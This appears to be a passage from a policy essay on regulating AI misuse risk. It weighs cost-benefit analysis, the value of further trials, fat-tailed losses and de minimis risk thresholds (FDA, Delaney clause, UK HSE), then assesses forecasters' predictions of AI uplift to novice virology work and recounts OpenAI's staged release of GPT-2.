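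| Initial risk of 1%, rising in the same proportion | $3.3 billion | $330 million |
| Safeguard averts 1% of the added risk | $40 million | $4 million |
| Righetti's estimate | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |

At a 10 percent chance of uplift, the highest value is about 1,500 times the lowest. Some decisions are the same despite this uncertainty. A filter that costs $1 million a year is worth buying in every row. Withholding a model at a cost to its users of $30 billion a year would not be worthwhile in any row of the last column, even if it averted all the added risk instead of a quarter. The $50 million filter is worth buying in five of the seven rows, so that decision depends on which inputs one believes.

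The 10 percent chance may be too high. After respondents learned the trial's actual result, their median forecast was that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030, far below the 25 percent in the example. But they may have underestimated AI progress, since Parry and colleagues note that scores on standard tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

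Uplift may not account for all of the added 0.4 points either. The forecasts include accidental releases, and a respondent who hears that AI has greatly helped novices may infer that other dangers have grown too. A filter on chatbots would do little about a leak from a professional laboratory.

### When to learn first

A regulator might do better to find out whether a safeguard is needed before paying for it. Suppose, in the case of the $50 million filter, that there is a 10 percent chance of a five-fold uplift and otherwise none. Buying the filter now brings an expected net gain of $50 million a year. If the regulator could learn the truth first, it would buy the filter only when needed, for a 10 percent chance of gaining $950 million, or $95 million on average. Perfect information is therefore worth $45 million a year.

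A trial the size of Active Site's would be nearly as good, because it would detect a five-fold increase about 99 percent of the time. Allowing for its small chance of error in either direction, it would be worth about $43 million if its result stayed useful for a year. The original trial cost $1.9 million.

But information is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose the feared effect is a doubling of novices' success, and that a doubling would do as much damage. The same trial would detect that effect only about 29 percent of the time, so a null result would lower the effect's probability only from 10 to about 7.5 percent. The filter would still be worth $75 million, which is more than it costs, so the regulator would keep it whatever the trial found and the $1.9 million would be wasted.

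Very cheap safeguards don't justify much research either. If the filter cost $1 million a year, even perfect information would save only $900,000 a year on average. The trial's results would have to stay relevant for more than two years to cover its cost, so it would be simpler to install the filter.

The real trial lowered the median forecast of an outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent among the 65 respondents who answered both surveys. If an outbreak would cause a $1 trillion loss, the estimated loss fell by $1 billion a year. The trial did not reduce the risk itself, so its value depends on whether anyone now makes better decisions about safeguards.

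Learning takes time, and whether to wait depends on which mistakes people can undo. Suppose a model would bring $300 million in benefits over its life, including $20 million in the first six months. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would cause $1 billion in expected losses, including $50 million in the first six months. A reliable trial takes six months. The developer has three options:

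- Publish the model's files now, for an expected gain of $200 million.
- Wait for the trial and publish only if the model is safe, for an expected gain of $252 million.
- Run the model on the company's own servers during the trial and withdraw it if it is dangerous, for an expected gain of $267 million.

The benefits of publishing now exceed the expected losses, so it passes the basic test, but it is still the worst option because nobody can take the files back. If the company can withdraw the model, the better choice is to release it and learn at the same time. If the danger in the first six months were greater, waiting would be better even for a model on the company's servers.

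Restrictions can be hard to undo as well. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, notes that greenhouse gases may build up irreversibly, but investments in clean technology may also prove an irreversible waste. A company can switch off a needless filter in a day, so it has little reason to wait before installing one. A legislature has more reason to wait for evidence if a law might permanently drive researchers out of a field and the harm it is meant to prevent is reversible. Weitzman also notes that slow disasters leave more time for correction than some others, such as those involving biotechnology. An engineered virus could spread widely before anyone discovered whether AI had helped make it.

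### Invented probabilities

Critics object that these calculations make guesses look more precise than they are. A 1,500-fold range seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliable estimates. Righetti could use historical cases and expert judgement, but still had to guess how many people in a million would try to make a virus in a given year.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), recommends methods from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers also estimate the risk of rare disasters. Assessors trace the steps that could lead to harm, record their assumptions, and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of using exact figures. This lets critics see which assumption they reject, but it does not make a bad guess accurate. Nuclear engineers also have much better data on how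 their equipment fails than anyone has on how terrorists will use AI.

A regulator can also work backwards from the filter's cost to the risk that would justify it. If the $50 million filter averts a quarter of a $1 trillion loss, it pays for itself when AI adds at least a one in 5,000 chance (0.02 percent) of an outbreak each year. People who can't agree whether the added risk is 0.1 or 1 percent can still agree that it is above 0.02 percent. Someone who rejects the filter because the probabilities are unknown is also relying on an estimate, because rejecting it on cost-benefit grounds makes sense only if the added risk is below 0.02 percent.

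This is a good answer when almost every plausible estimate falls on the same side of the line. It is less convincing when the estimates fall on both sides, as they do for the $50 million filter once its critics include the 10 percent chance of uplift. Kaplow warns that discomfort with prior probabilities should not keep officials from using them, just as doctors must consider how common a disease is when they interpret a test. But doctors can count past patients, and officials cannot do the same for future AI misuse. When estimates of misuse conflict, officials should therefore be readier to choose reversible measures and to pay for better evidence.

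### Fat tails and unlimited losses

Another objection is that the expected loss may have no limit. Weitzman argues that the most extreme disasters are too rare for us to learn their probability from past experience. When people account for this ignorance, the distribution of possible losses often has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability falls only slowly as the losses grow.

If each tenfold increase in the size of a disaster makes it only five times less likely, then each tenfold step in size adds twice as much to the expected loss as the previous step, and the total grows without limit. If each tenfold increase made a disaster 20 times less likely, each step would add half as much as the previous one, and the total would be finite.

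Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which the expected value of slightly more future consumption is infinite unless the analyst sets a limit, such as a cap on how much people would pay to avoid extinction. The result of the analysis can then depend on that limit. Weitzman would keep cost-benefit analysis, but he puts the burden of proof on those who ignore unlikely, extreme outcomes, who must explain why these would not change their advice.

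Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that this reversal of the burden "needs to be qualified", because the theorem requires very strong assumptions. Besides a fat tail, it requires that people regard losing all consumption as infinitely bad. Such people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the earth, and real societies do not behave this way. Economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 were often severe, but very large ones were too rare to make the expected loss infinite under normal assumptions about risk aversion.

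Nordhaus illustrates the difference with a building code for an earthquake zone. Officials might begin with the worst earthquake expected in a century and require builders to stay 100 metres from the fault. As they consider ever rarer earthquakes, the safe distance may settle at some larger figure. The rarer earthquakes then affect the answer, but the calculation still produces one. In the case the dismal theorem describes, the distance keeps growing and no best policy exists. In the version published the next year, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

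The world's population limits how many people an outbreak can kill, so the loss from AI misuse is finite unless one treats extinction as infinitely bad. But rare, extreme outbreaks may still account for the largest part of the expected loss. The example used a loss of $1 trillion, roughly that of the smallest outbreak the forecasters were asked to consider. If one outbreak in 100 did 1,000 times as much damage, the average loss would be about $11 trillion, and the safeguard would be worth $11 billion a year instead of $1 billion.

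Weitzman's demand for an explanation is therefore reasonable, though the answer may not favour restriction. Nordhaus points out that extreme outcomes don't affect a choice between policies if none of the policies could prevent them. If the worst outbreaks would come from expert government programmes that don't need a chatbot, a filter would not prevent them and the extra $10 billion would disappear. Remedies can have fat tails too, as Weitzman acknowledges for nuclear power and proposals to cool the planet artificially.

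### Different people pay for different errors

Adding up costs and benefits can hide who bears them. In Douglas's dioxin example, excessive regulation costs industry money, while weak regulation harms the public's health. With AI, a false alarm mostly hurts developers and the people who would have benefited from the model, while a missed harm could kill people who never used it. The total also depends on putting a price on their lives. Righetti's figures imply about $8 million per death, and someone who rejects that price, or objects to pricing lives at all, will reject the result.

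Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can give extra weight to losses that fall on people who get nothing in return, or require those who benefit to compensate the victims. Extra weight makes a missed harm count for more, which lowers the standard of proof for justifying a safeguard. Compensation works well for a hospital that loses money in a cyberattack, but it can't help people who have died.

Because losses fall unevenly, it also matters who does the calculation. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and can lose no more than that, however much damage its model does. With a 10 percent chance of uplift, the filter that is worth $100 million a year to society would save the company at most $1 million a year. If the company considers only its own finances, it will refuse to spend $50 million on the filter, even if it accepts every estimate in the example. A regulator who lets the company set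 the standard of proof should therefore expect it to demand far more evidence of danger than the public would.

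## The de minimis view that some risks are too small to act on

A regulator who weighs costs and benefits has to study a risk before deciding whether to act on it. People who hold the de minimis view would drop some risks as too small after only a rough look. The name comes from a legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, meaning the law does not concern itself with trifles.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish two forms of the principle. The philosopher Martin Peterson considers a risk de minimis if its probability falls below some threshold, however bad the outcome would be. Joseph Fiksel, who wrote about risk regulation in the 1980s, considers a risk de minimis if its expected harm falls below a threshold.

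Suppose there is a one in ten million chance of an epidemic that would kill 100 million people. A regulator who ignores probabilities below one in a million would disregard this risk, but one who ignores only expected harms of less than one death would still consider it, because the expected harm is ten deaths.

Ignoring a risk is also different from accepting it. A patient who accepts a high risk of side effects because a medicine works well has still weighed that risk against the benefit, whereas people who treat a risk as de minimis leave it out of the comparison.

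### One in a million

American food law initially made no exception for small cancer risks. Under the Delaney clause of 1958, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The FDA had recently allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, and Representative James Delaney wanted the door to such exceptions "slammed shut and locked". Scientists told Congress that nobody could determine a safe dose.

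In the 1960s Congress relaxed the rule for drugs given to farm animals, allowing a cancer-causing drug if it left "no residue" in food. But chemists can never show that there is no residue, only that there is less than their test can detect. Rodricks, a former FDA scientist, recalls in his memoir *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* that this put safety "in the hands of analytical chemists". The FDA might allow more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one because the test for the potent one was less sensitive.

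The agency therefore needed an amount small enough to treat as zero. In 1961 the statistician Nathan Mantel and a colleague called a dose "virtually safe" if it gave a person a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million. The FDA proposed that figure in 1973 and raised it to 1 in a million in 1977. According to *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*, a set of anonymous notes on the official notices, the agency explained in 1979 that the permitted risk should not significantly increase human cancer but should otherwise "be as high as possible", so that farmers could use the drugs. Rodricks calls the number a policy choice, not a scientific one. The FDA still uses it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987).

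The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then tried to apply the same reasoning to the Delaney clause itself. In 1988 it found that four pesticides caused cancer but kept allowing them in processed foods because it considered the risk de minimis. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that decision aside in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The EPA had a reasonable practical argument, since a National Academy of Sciences study suggested that strict enforcement would ban some pesticides while permitting more dangerous ones, because the clause applied only to residues that became more concentrated during processing. The judges replied that the statute was "clear and mandatory" and that any change was up to Congress.

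In 1996, Congress removed pesticide residues from the legal definition of a food additive, so the Delaney clause no longer applied to them (Turner 1998, *Delaney Lives!*). Congress instead required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from residues, which the accompanying report equated with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The clause still applied to other additives.

Lawmakers writing rules for AI could run into the same difficulty. If a statute banned any model that helps people build weapons, a court might well refuse to add an exception for trivial help, however sensible the exception would be.

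Regulators do not always use one in a million as the threshold. According to the National Academies, the EPA decided after a 1987 court ruling that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the person most exposed to an air pollutant, while aiming for 1 in a million for as many people as possible. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, also counts rules based on the "100-year flood" as de minimis tests, although such a flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year.

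### The British limits

British regulators use two thresholds for risk. In 1986, the inspector for the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE (1988) did so for nuclear power, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to other industries in 2001.

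A risk above the upper line is unacceptable, whatever its benefits, while one below the lower line is broadly acceptable. Between the lines, a risk is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means paying for every safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. According to Risktec, a safety consultancy, the upper line is usually a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower line is usually 1 in a million for both.

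The FDA and Britain's HSE both set the floor at one in a million, but the FDA's figure covers a lifetime and HSE's covers a single year. Over 75 years, HSE's figure adds up to about 75 in a million. Inspectors would not usually ask a company to do more about a risk below the British floor, but the company must still take any precaution that is reasonably practicable.

These limits protect each individual, and an accident that kills many people at once may need a separate limit. For a single major industrial activity, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, quotes a policy that decisions about safety spending should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions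 in COMAH* states that inspectors do not currently force companies to reduce risks that are purely of this kind, so the 1 in 5,000 figure is a serious benchmark but not a strict legal limit.

### Why have a floor?

An agency that receives a thousand warnings but has staff to investigate only twenty needs some way to discard the rest, and ignoring risks below a low threshold is quick. Adler considers this the only possible justification for a threshold, since policymakers with unlimited time and perfect reasoning could weigh every risk, however small.

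A probability floor also protects against catastrophes that people make up. Suppose someone claims that a new chatbot has a one in a trillion chance of causing human extinction, which would prevent 10 quadrillion future people from living. The expected loss is 10,000 lives. At $8 million a life, roughly the price implied by Righetti's estimates, it would be worth spending $80 billion to remove the danger. If critics object that one in a trillion is too high, the claimant can divide it by a thousand and imagine a thousand times as many people, which leaves the expected loss the same. No experiment could settle the dispute, because nobody can measure probabilities that small.

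Only a floor on probability keeps regulators from having to act on invented disasters. A claimant can always get past a floor on expected harm by imagining more victims. But a regulator who uses a floor on probability must also disregard how terrible a real catastrophe would be if its probability falls below the floor. This drawback is hard to avoid for anyone who wants protection from invented disasters.

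The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard the problem is in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each later trade also offers ten times as many years, with a probability 0.1 percent lower than the last. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in a billion trillion of living another day.

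Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would stop after about 13,800 trades. That avoids disaster, but it means refusing ten times as many years of life to keep an extra one in a billion chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call this policy "timid" and the policy of accepting every trade "reckless". They prove that the only alternative to both is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Defenders of a probability threshold can therefore fairly reply that its odd consequences don't refute it, since every alternative has odd consequences too.

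But few forecasts of AI misuse are anywhere near this small. The median forecast of a major human-caused outbreak is 0.2 percent, which is 2,000 times one in a million. An argument for ignoring one-in-a-trillion risks does not justify dismissing a risk of that size.

### Dividing risks and adding them up

Any exact threshold looks arbitrary. Peterson asks why we should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is a thousandth of a percent larger. Peterson also doesn't think we can ignore a risk just because nature already exposes us to one of the same size, since some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious. Peterson's solution is a vague threshold, like the one for baldness, where we can recognise clear cases without being able to say exactly how many hairs a person must lose to be bald.

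A vague threshold avoids the problem of picking an arbitrary number, but Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no threshold, exact or vague, suits every population. A one in a trillion risk, which Peterson assumes nobody doubts is negligible, would kill about 100 million people if 100 billion billion people faced it. In a village of 100 people, a risk of 1 in 10,000 each would leave a 99 percent chance that nobody died. A sensible threshold must therefore depend on how many people face the risk.

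Whether a risk is too small to act on depends on how we group risks. If a chemical gives everyone in a country of 330 million a one in a million chance of death, a town of 10,000 people has only about a 1 percent chance of losing anyone, so its council may reasonably ignore the chemical. But if all 33,000 such towns do the same, about 330 people will die. Turner raised this problem about the 1996 pesticide law, asking whether regulators could allow 250 cancers per pesticide, or 500, or more.

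Risks from AI are just as easy to divide. If a billion people used AI and together accounted for the 0.2 percent chance of an outbreak, the average user would add only a 2 in a trillion chance. A company could make its contribution look negligible by reporting it per user, per conversation or per update.

Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a regulator would have to apply the threshold to the whole population over time, allowing for other products companies might introduce later. Nobody can do that calculation. Even if someone could, the effort involved would defeat the purpose of the threshold, which was to save effort.

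Regulators can make it harder for a company to shrink its risk by redefining the unit of measurement if they fix that unit in advance. For example, U.S. aviation guidance limits the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. An AI regulator could similarly set a limit for all developers together and give each a share. If the total were 1 in 10,000 a year and there were 20 developers, each could add 1 in 200,000. The regulator would have to adjust the shares whenever a new developer appeared.

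Another objection from Lundgren and Stefánsson applies only to people who would ignore small risks *completely*. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical except that one has a tiny chance of giving a child cancer. If that chance is below the floor, a regulator who follows the principle must treat the paints as equally good, although the safer one is obviously better. The British scheme avoids this mistake because it requires companies to take free precautions even against broadly acceptable risks. An AI developer facing such a risk would likewise have to install a filter that cost almost nothing and inconvenienced nobody.

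Other philosophers have tried to repair the principle. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, would ignore possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. A possibility is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. On this account, negligible risks cannot add up to one that we must consider. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, offer three arguments against the proposal, and Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The proposal seems a poor guide to misuse. An attack would be highly abnormal, because almost nobody wants to start an epidemic, but we should expect a few highly abnormal people among a billion users.

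A minimum risk threshold is easier to defend as a way of deciding what to study first. An agency can set a small risk aside, take cheap precautions in the meantime, and return to it when new evidence appears. Adler warns that even then, nobody has shown which specific thresholds are worth having.

### A small risk to each person

How small a catastrophic risk looks depends heavily on whether one measures the risk to each person or the chance of the event. If the outbreak with a 0.2 percent yearly chance would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 200 deaths a year. Spread over about 8.2 billion people, that is a yearly risk of 2.4 in 100 million per person, about a fortieth of HSE's floor for individuals. But over 75 years, each person's risk is about 1.8 in a million, which is above the FDA's floor.

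The same outbreak has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year. That is ten times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50 people, and the outbreak would kill 2,000 times as many.

The comparison does not show that AI exceeds the British limit, because the forecast Parry and colleagues collected covers every human-caused outbreak, including laboratory leaks and attacks without AI. If AI accounted for a tenth of the 0.2 percent, it would add 1 in 5,000, which is exactly the limit. A quarter of the forecasters initially put the total risk at 1 in 20,000 or less, so they would have placed AI's share under the limit.

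HSE also set its limit for a single installation. If 1,000 sites each operated at the limit, Britain could expect such an accident every five years. It would be fairer to compare the limit with one developer's contribution. If five developers equally shared a risk of 1 in 5,000, each would contribute 1 in 25,000.

But a limit designed for 50 deaths is far too generous for 100,000, because it would be hard to justify tolerating the larger disaster as often as the smaller one. If a regulator lowered the tolerable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit would be 1 in 10 million a year, and each of the five developers would exceed it by a factor of 400. HSE did not propose this extension, and another regulator might choose a different one.

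Averaging the risk over the whole world hides that the deaths would happen together. In most years nobody would die, but in one year 100,000 people would, with hospitals overwhelmed and economies shut down. A small average risk per person therefore doesn't make the overall risk negligible, and the chance of such an event is a good reason to investigate how much AI contributes to it.

### Unmeasured and tiny risks

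To classify a risk as de minimis, a regulator needs evidence that the risk's upper bound is below the threshold. A null result often doesn't provide that evidence.

Peterson uses an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to show why an undetectable risk need not be small. Suppose 1,000 people take in a substance that raises each person's chance of death by half a percentage point, killing about five of them. If none of the 1,000 would otherwise have died, the five deaths are easy to notice. If about 100 would have died anyway, the substance is just as deadly, but nobody can detect its effect because chance alone often moves the number of deaths by nine or ten.

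Under the FDA's rule on animal drugs, finding no residue counts in a drug's favour only if the test is sensitive enough to detect the amount that corresponds to a one-in-a-million risk. By the same logic, a trial that finds no uplift should count as reassurance only about effects it could have detected.

For AI misuse, that standard is very demanding. Forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with an extra 0.4 percentage points of outbreak risk. If that extra risk shrank in proportion for smaller effects, which is only a rough assumption, a 20 percent increase in novices' success would add 0.02 points, or 1 in 5,000. To have a 90 percent chance of ruling out an increase that small, a trial would need more than 6,000 people in each group, about 80 times as many as Active Site had. Even that trial could only show that the added risk was no higher than HSE's limit for an intolerable accident,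 which is far above any level HSE would call broadly acceptable.

Even a large uplift might add very little danger if hardly anyone attempts an attack, or if suppliers reliably stop novices from buying what they need. A developer could combine evidence of either with a null result and argue that the total risk is below the floor. Koessler and colleagues caution that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base such decisions on alone, and that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

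A de minimis rule must also specify who has to prove that a risk is above or below the threshold. The FDA requires the drug company to supply a sensitive enough test and show that residues stay below the threshold. In the Benzene case, OSHA had to show that the risk was significant. If an AI regulator followed the FDA, a developer would have to measure a risk before calling it negligible, but under the Benzene rule the developer would not need to measure it.

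## How much weight forecasts of misuse can bear

The 0.2 percent yearly chance of a major human-caused outbreak is the median of 65 people's judgements, not a measurement. Supporters of the four views disagree about whether such an estimate counts as evidence. Those who hold the cost-benefit view need probabilities for their calculations, and supporters of precaution can cite these estimates to show that a threat is credible. Many people who hold the evidence-first view would give the estimates almost no weight.

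### Probabilities without past data

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer can combine records of thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to work out how often large ones happen. A forecaster who has neither records nor a reliable theory can only offer a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that all estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are personal judgements, and that nobody can check them. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they write in a passage of their book *AI Snake Oil* that Casper and colleagues quote. (Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, their 10 percent predictions come true about 10 percent of the time.)

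They also argue that a good track record on other questions reveals little about skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a rival does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The rival would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about 100 million forecasts to reliably detect the rival's worse score under a common scoring rule. The same rule gives an unlimited penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to err on the high side.

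The figure of 100 million depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Exaggeration could be detected with far fewer questions if they were all about rare events. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts look too high, because if they were accurate, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time. For forecasts of 0.3 percent, about 1,000 events would be enough. Forecasters might find that many questions about cyberattacks, but they cannot for engineered epidemics, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting other rare events carries over to epidemics.

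We also will not be able to tell after 2028 which of the outbreak forecasts for that year were right. If no outbreak happens, that is what people who put the risk at 0.005 percent and people who put it at 1 percent both expected.

Narayanan and Kapoor were criticizing forecasts of extinction. Forecasters of misuse have more data, since there have been biological attacks, laboratory accidents and many cyberattacks. But past records may not reflect the risks of new technology. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal observes that a count of deaths caused by AI so far would probably suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe current systems, not the future ones people worry about. Records of biological attacks from before capable chatbots have the same weakness.

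### Does refusing to estimate assume a probability?

A common reply is that people who refuse to estimate a risk still assume something about it, as a regulator does by rejecting the $50 million filter because nobody knows the risk. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restricting AI, then nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can be useful to policymakers.

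The reply that inaction is itself a bet on a low probability proves less than it seems to. A jury that acquits for lack of evidence does not claim that the defendant is probably innocent. It follows a rule about what to do when the evidence falls short, and a government could follow a similar rule for AI without estimating the probability of misuse. Inaction is a bet only for someone who has already agreed to weigh expected harms. But the government would still have to justify its rule, and it cannot do so on the grounds that nobody knows the probability, because that is equally true whichever side the rule favours. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reliability therefore depends on their separate argument about liberty.

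Policymakers can also express uncertainty without settling on a single probability, as *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader sensibly asked that such policies also work if the risk is high. A policy chosen only because it does no harm when risk is low may be much too weak if the risk is high.

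Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores, because these events happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record. Laboratory trial results are similar, and a large panel tried to predict one.

### How the panel did

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, Parry and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Respondents predicted what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. The table shows the median forecasts, and its last column shows the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

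| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters were the most accurate, but they still expected three times as many successes with AI as there were. If their forecast of 16 percent had been the true rate, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes less than 1 percent of the time. The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do this work daily forget how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the gap between their forecasts and everyone else's could be partly chance.

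The virologists badly misjudged how hard the tasks were, but they came closer than the superforecasters to the actual relative effect of AI. Their median forecasts implied that AI would raise novices' success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' implied that AI would double it. The trial was too small to rule out either ratio. So the superforecasters better predicted how many novices would succeed, but they haven't shown that they better predict how much AI helps, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

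### Was the update too small?

About three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They may seem stubborn, given how wrong most of them had been about the trial.

A modest change is reasonable, partly because the forecast also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by experts. Suppose someone had thought that novices with AI accounted for a quarter of the 0.3 percent. Even proof that AI gives novices no help should have lowered that person's forecast only to 0.225 percent, not to 0.2. The trial was also far from proof. Suppose a respondent had thought "no effect" and "AI doubles success" equally likely, and had put the outbreak risk at 0.2 percent in the first case and 0.4 percent in the second. The trial's evidence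 on that question should have moved this person's forecast from 0.3 to about 0.26 percent. Attackers in 2028 will also have models three years newer than the ones in the trial.

The panel's answers to hypothetical questions, however, suggest that the actual cut of a third was, if anything, a little small. For a repeat of the trial, their median outbreak forecast was 0.7 percent if a quarter of the AI group succeeded and 0.3 percent if one in 20 did. By that measure, people who had expected 27 percent to succeed and saw 5 percent do so should have cut their estimates by more than half. The comparison is rough, because the hypothetical trial used newer models and the medians may come from different people.

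A cut of a third therefore seems reasonable for the group. Respondents also cut their forecasts that novices could complete a whole virus-building protocol by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak. This makes sense because the trial tested laboratory skill directly and outbreak risk only indirectly. The trial alone doesn't explain as easily why nine respondents raised their forecasts, but they may have been reacting to three more months of AI progress.

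The update is weaker evidence on whether 0.2 percent is right. Respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, and the range of opinion narrowed. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when there is little evidence, forecasters may settle near numbers that others have published. The respondents who best predicted the trial also did not hold a very different view of the danger. The 15 most accurate went from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. That is about half the panel's median, a small difference compared with the 200-fold gap between the panel's lower and upper quarters at the start.

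### An error in the opposite direction

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters underestimated AI. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most thought that no model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

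The experts had also predicted that this event would raise the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel, o3 had already matched the virologists, and the median forecast was still 0.3 percent. The two panels had different members, so the experts may not have changed their minds. Still, a government that had planned to treat the risk as 1.5 percent once a model passed the test would have relied on a figure that a similar panel did not support after a model had passed. People may give a test score more importance while it is hypothetical than after a model has reached it and little else has changed. That could mean the original forecast was too high, or that people get used to danger.

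Models did well on a written test sooner than forecasters expected, but novices did worse in a laboratory than forecasters expected. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a regulator can't correct for both by adjusting every alarming forecast up or every one down.

Comparisons between forecasts may be more useful than the forecasts themselves. The experts in the earlier survey thought the risk would be 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought it would fall to 0.4 percent if companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If both numbers were ten times too high, the two measures would still remove about two thirds of the risk. The regulator would need to know the true level of risk only when deciding how much to spend on the measures.

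### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but released only a small version. The technology site Synced (2019) reported that the company withheld the full model's code and training data because people might use the model to generate fake news, among other things. Larger versions followed in stages. In August, after releasing one about half the full size, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the smaller version changed its mind. OpenAI had delayed the release because of predicted misuse, but it planned to extend the delay only if new evidence supported doing so.

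When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code, instructions or actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little further risk.

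Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months, so the lack of misuse in that time is weak evidence of what would have happened if the company had published it in February. This makes GPT-2 a weaker example of AI companies exaggerating danger than it first appears. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not see every threat, and expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably. Bengio and colleagues have since found robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media, though these include images and video as well as text. The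 people who worried about GPT-2 seem to have foreseen what generated media could be used for, but expected a model to be good enough sooner than it was. The false alarm did fairly little harm, since it only delayed a research model by nine months.

### Cyberattacks

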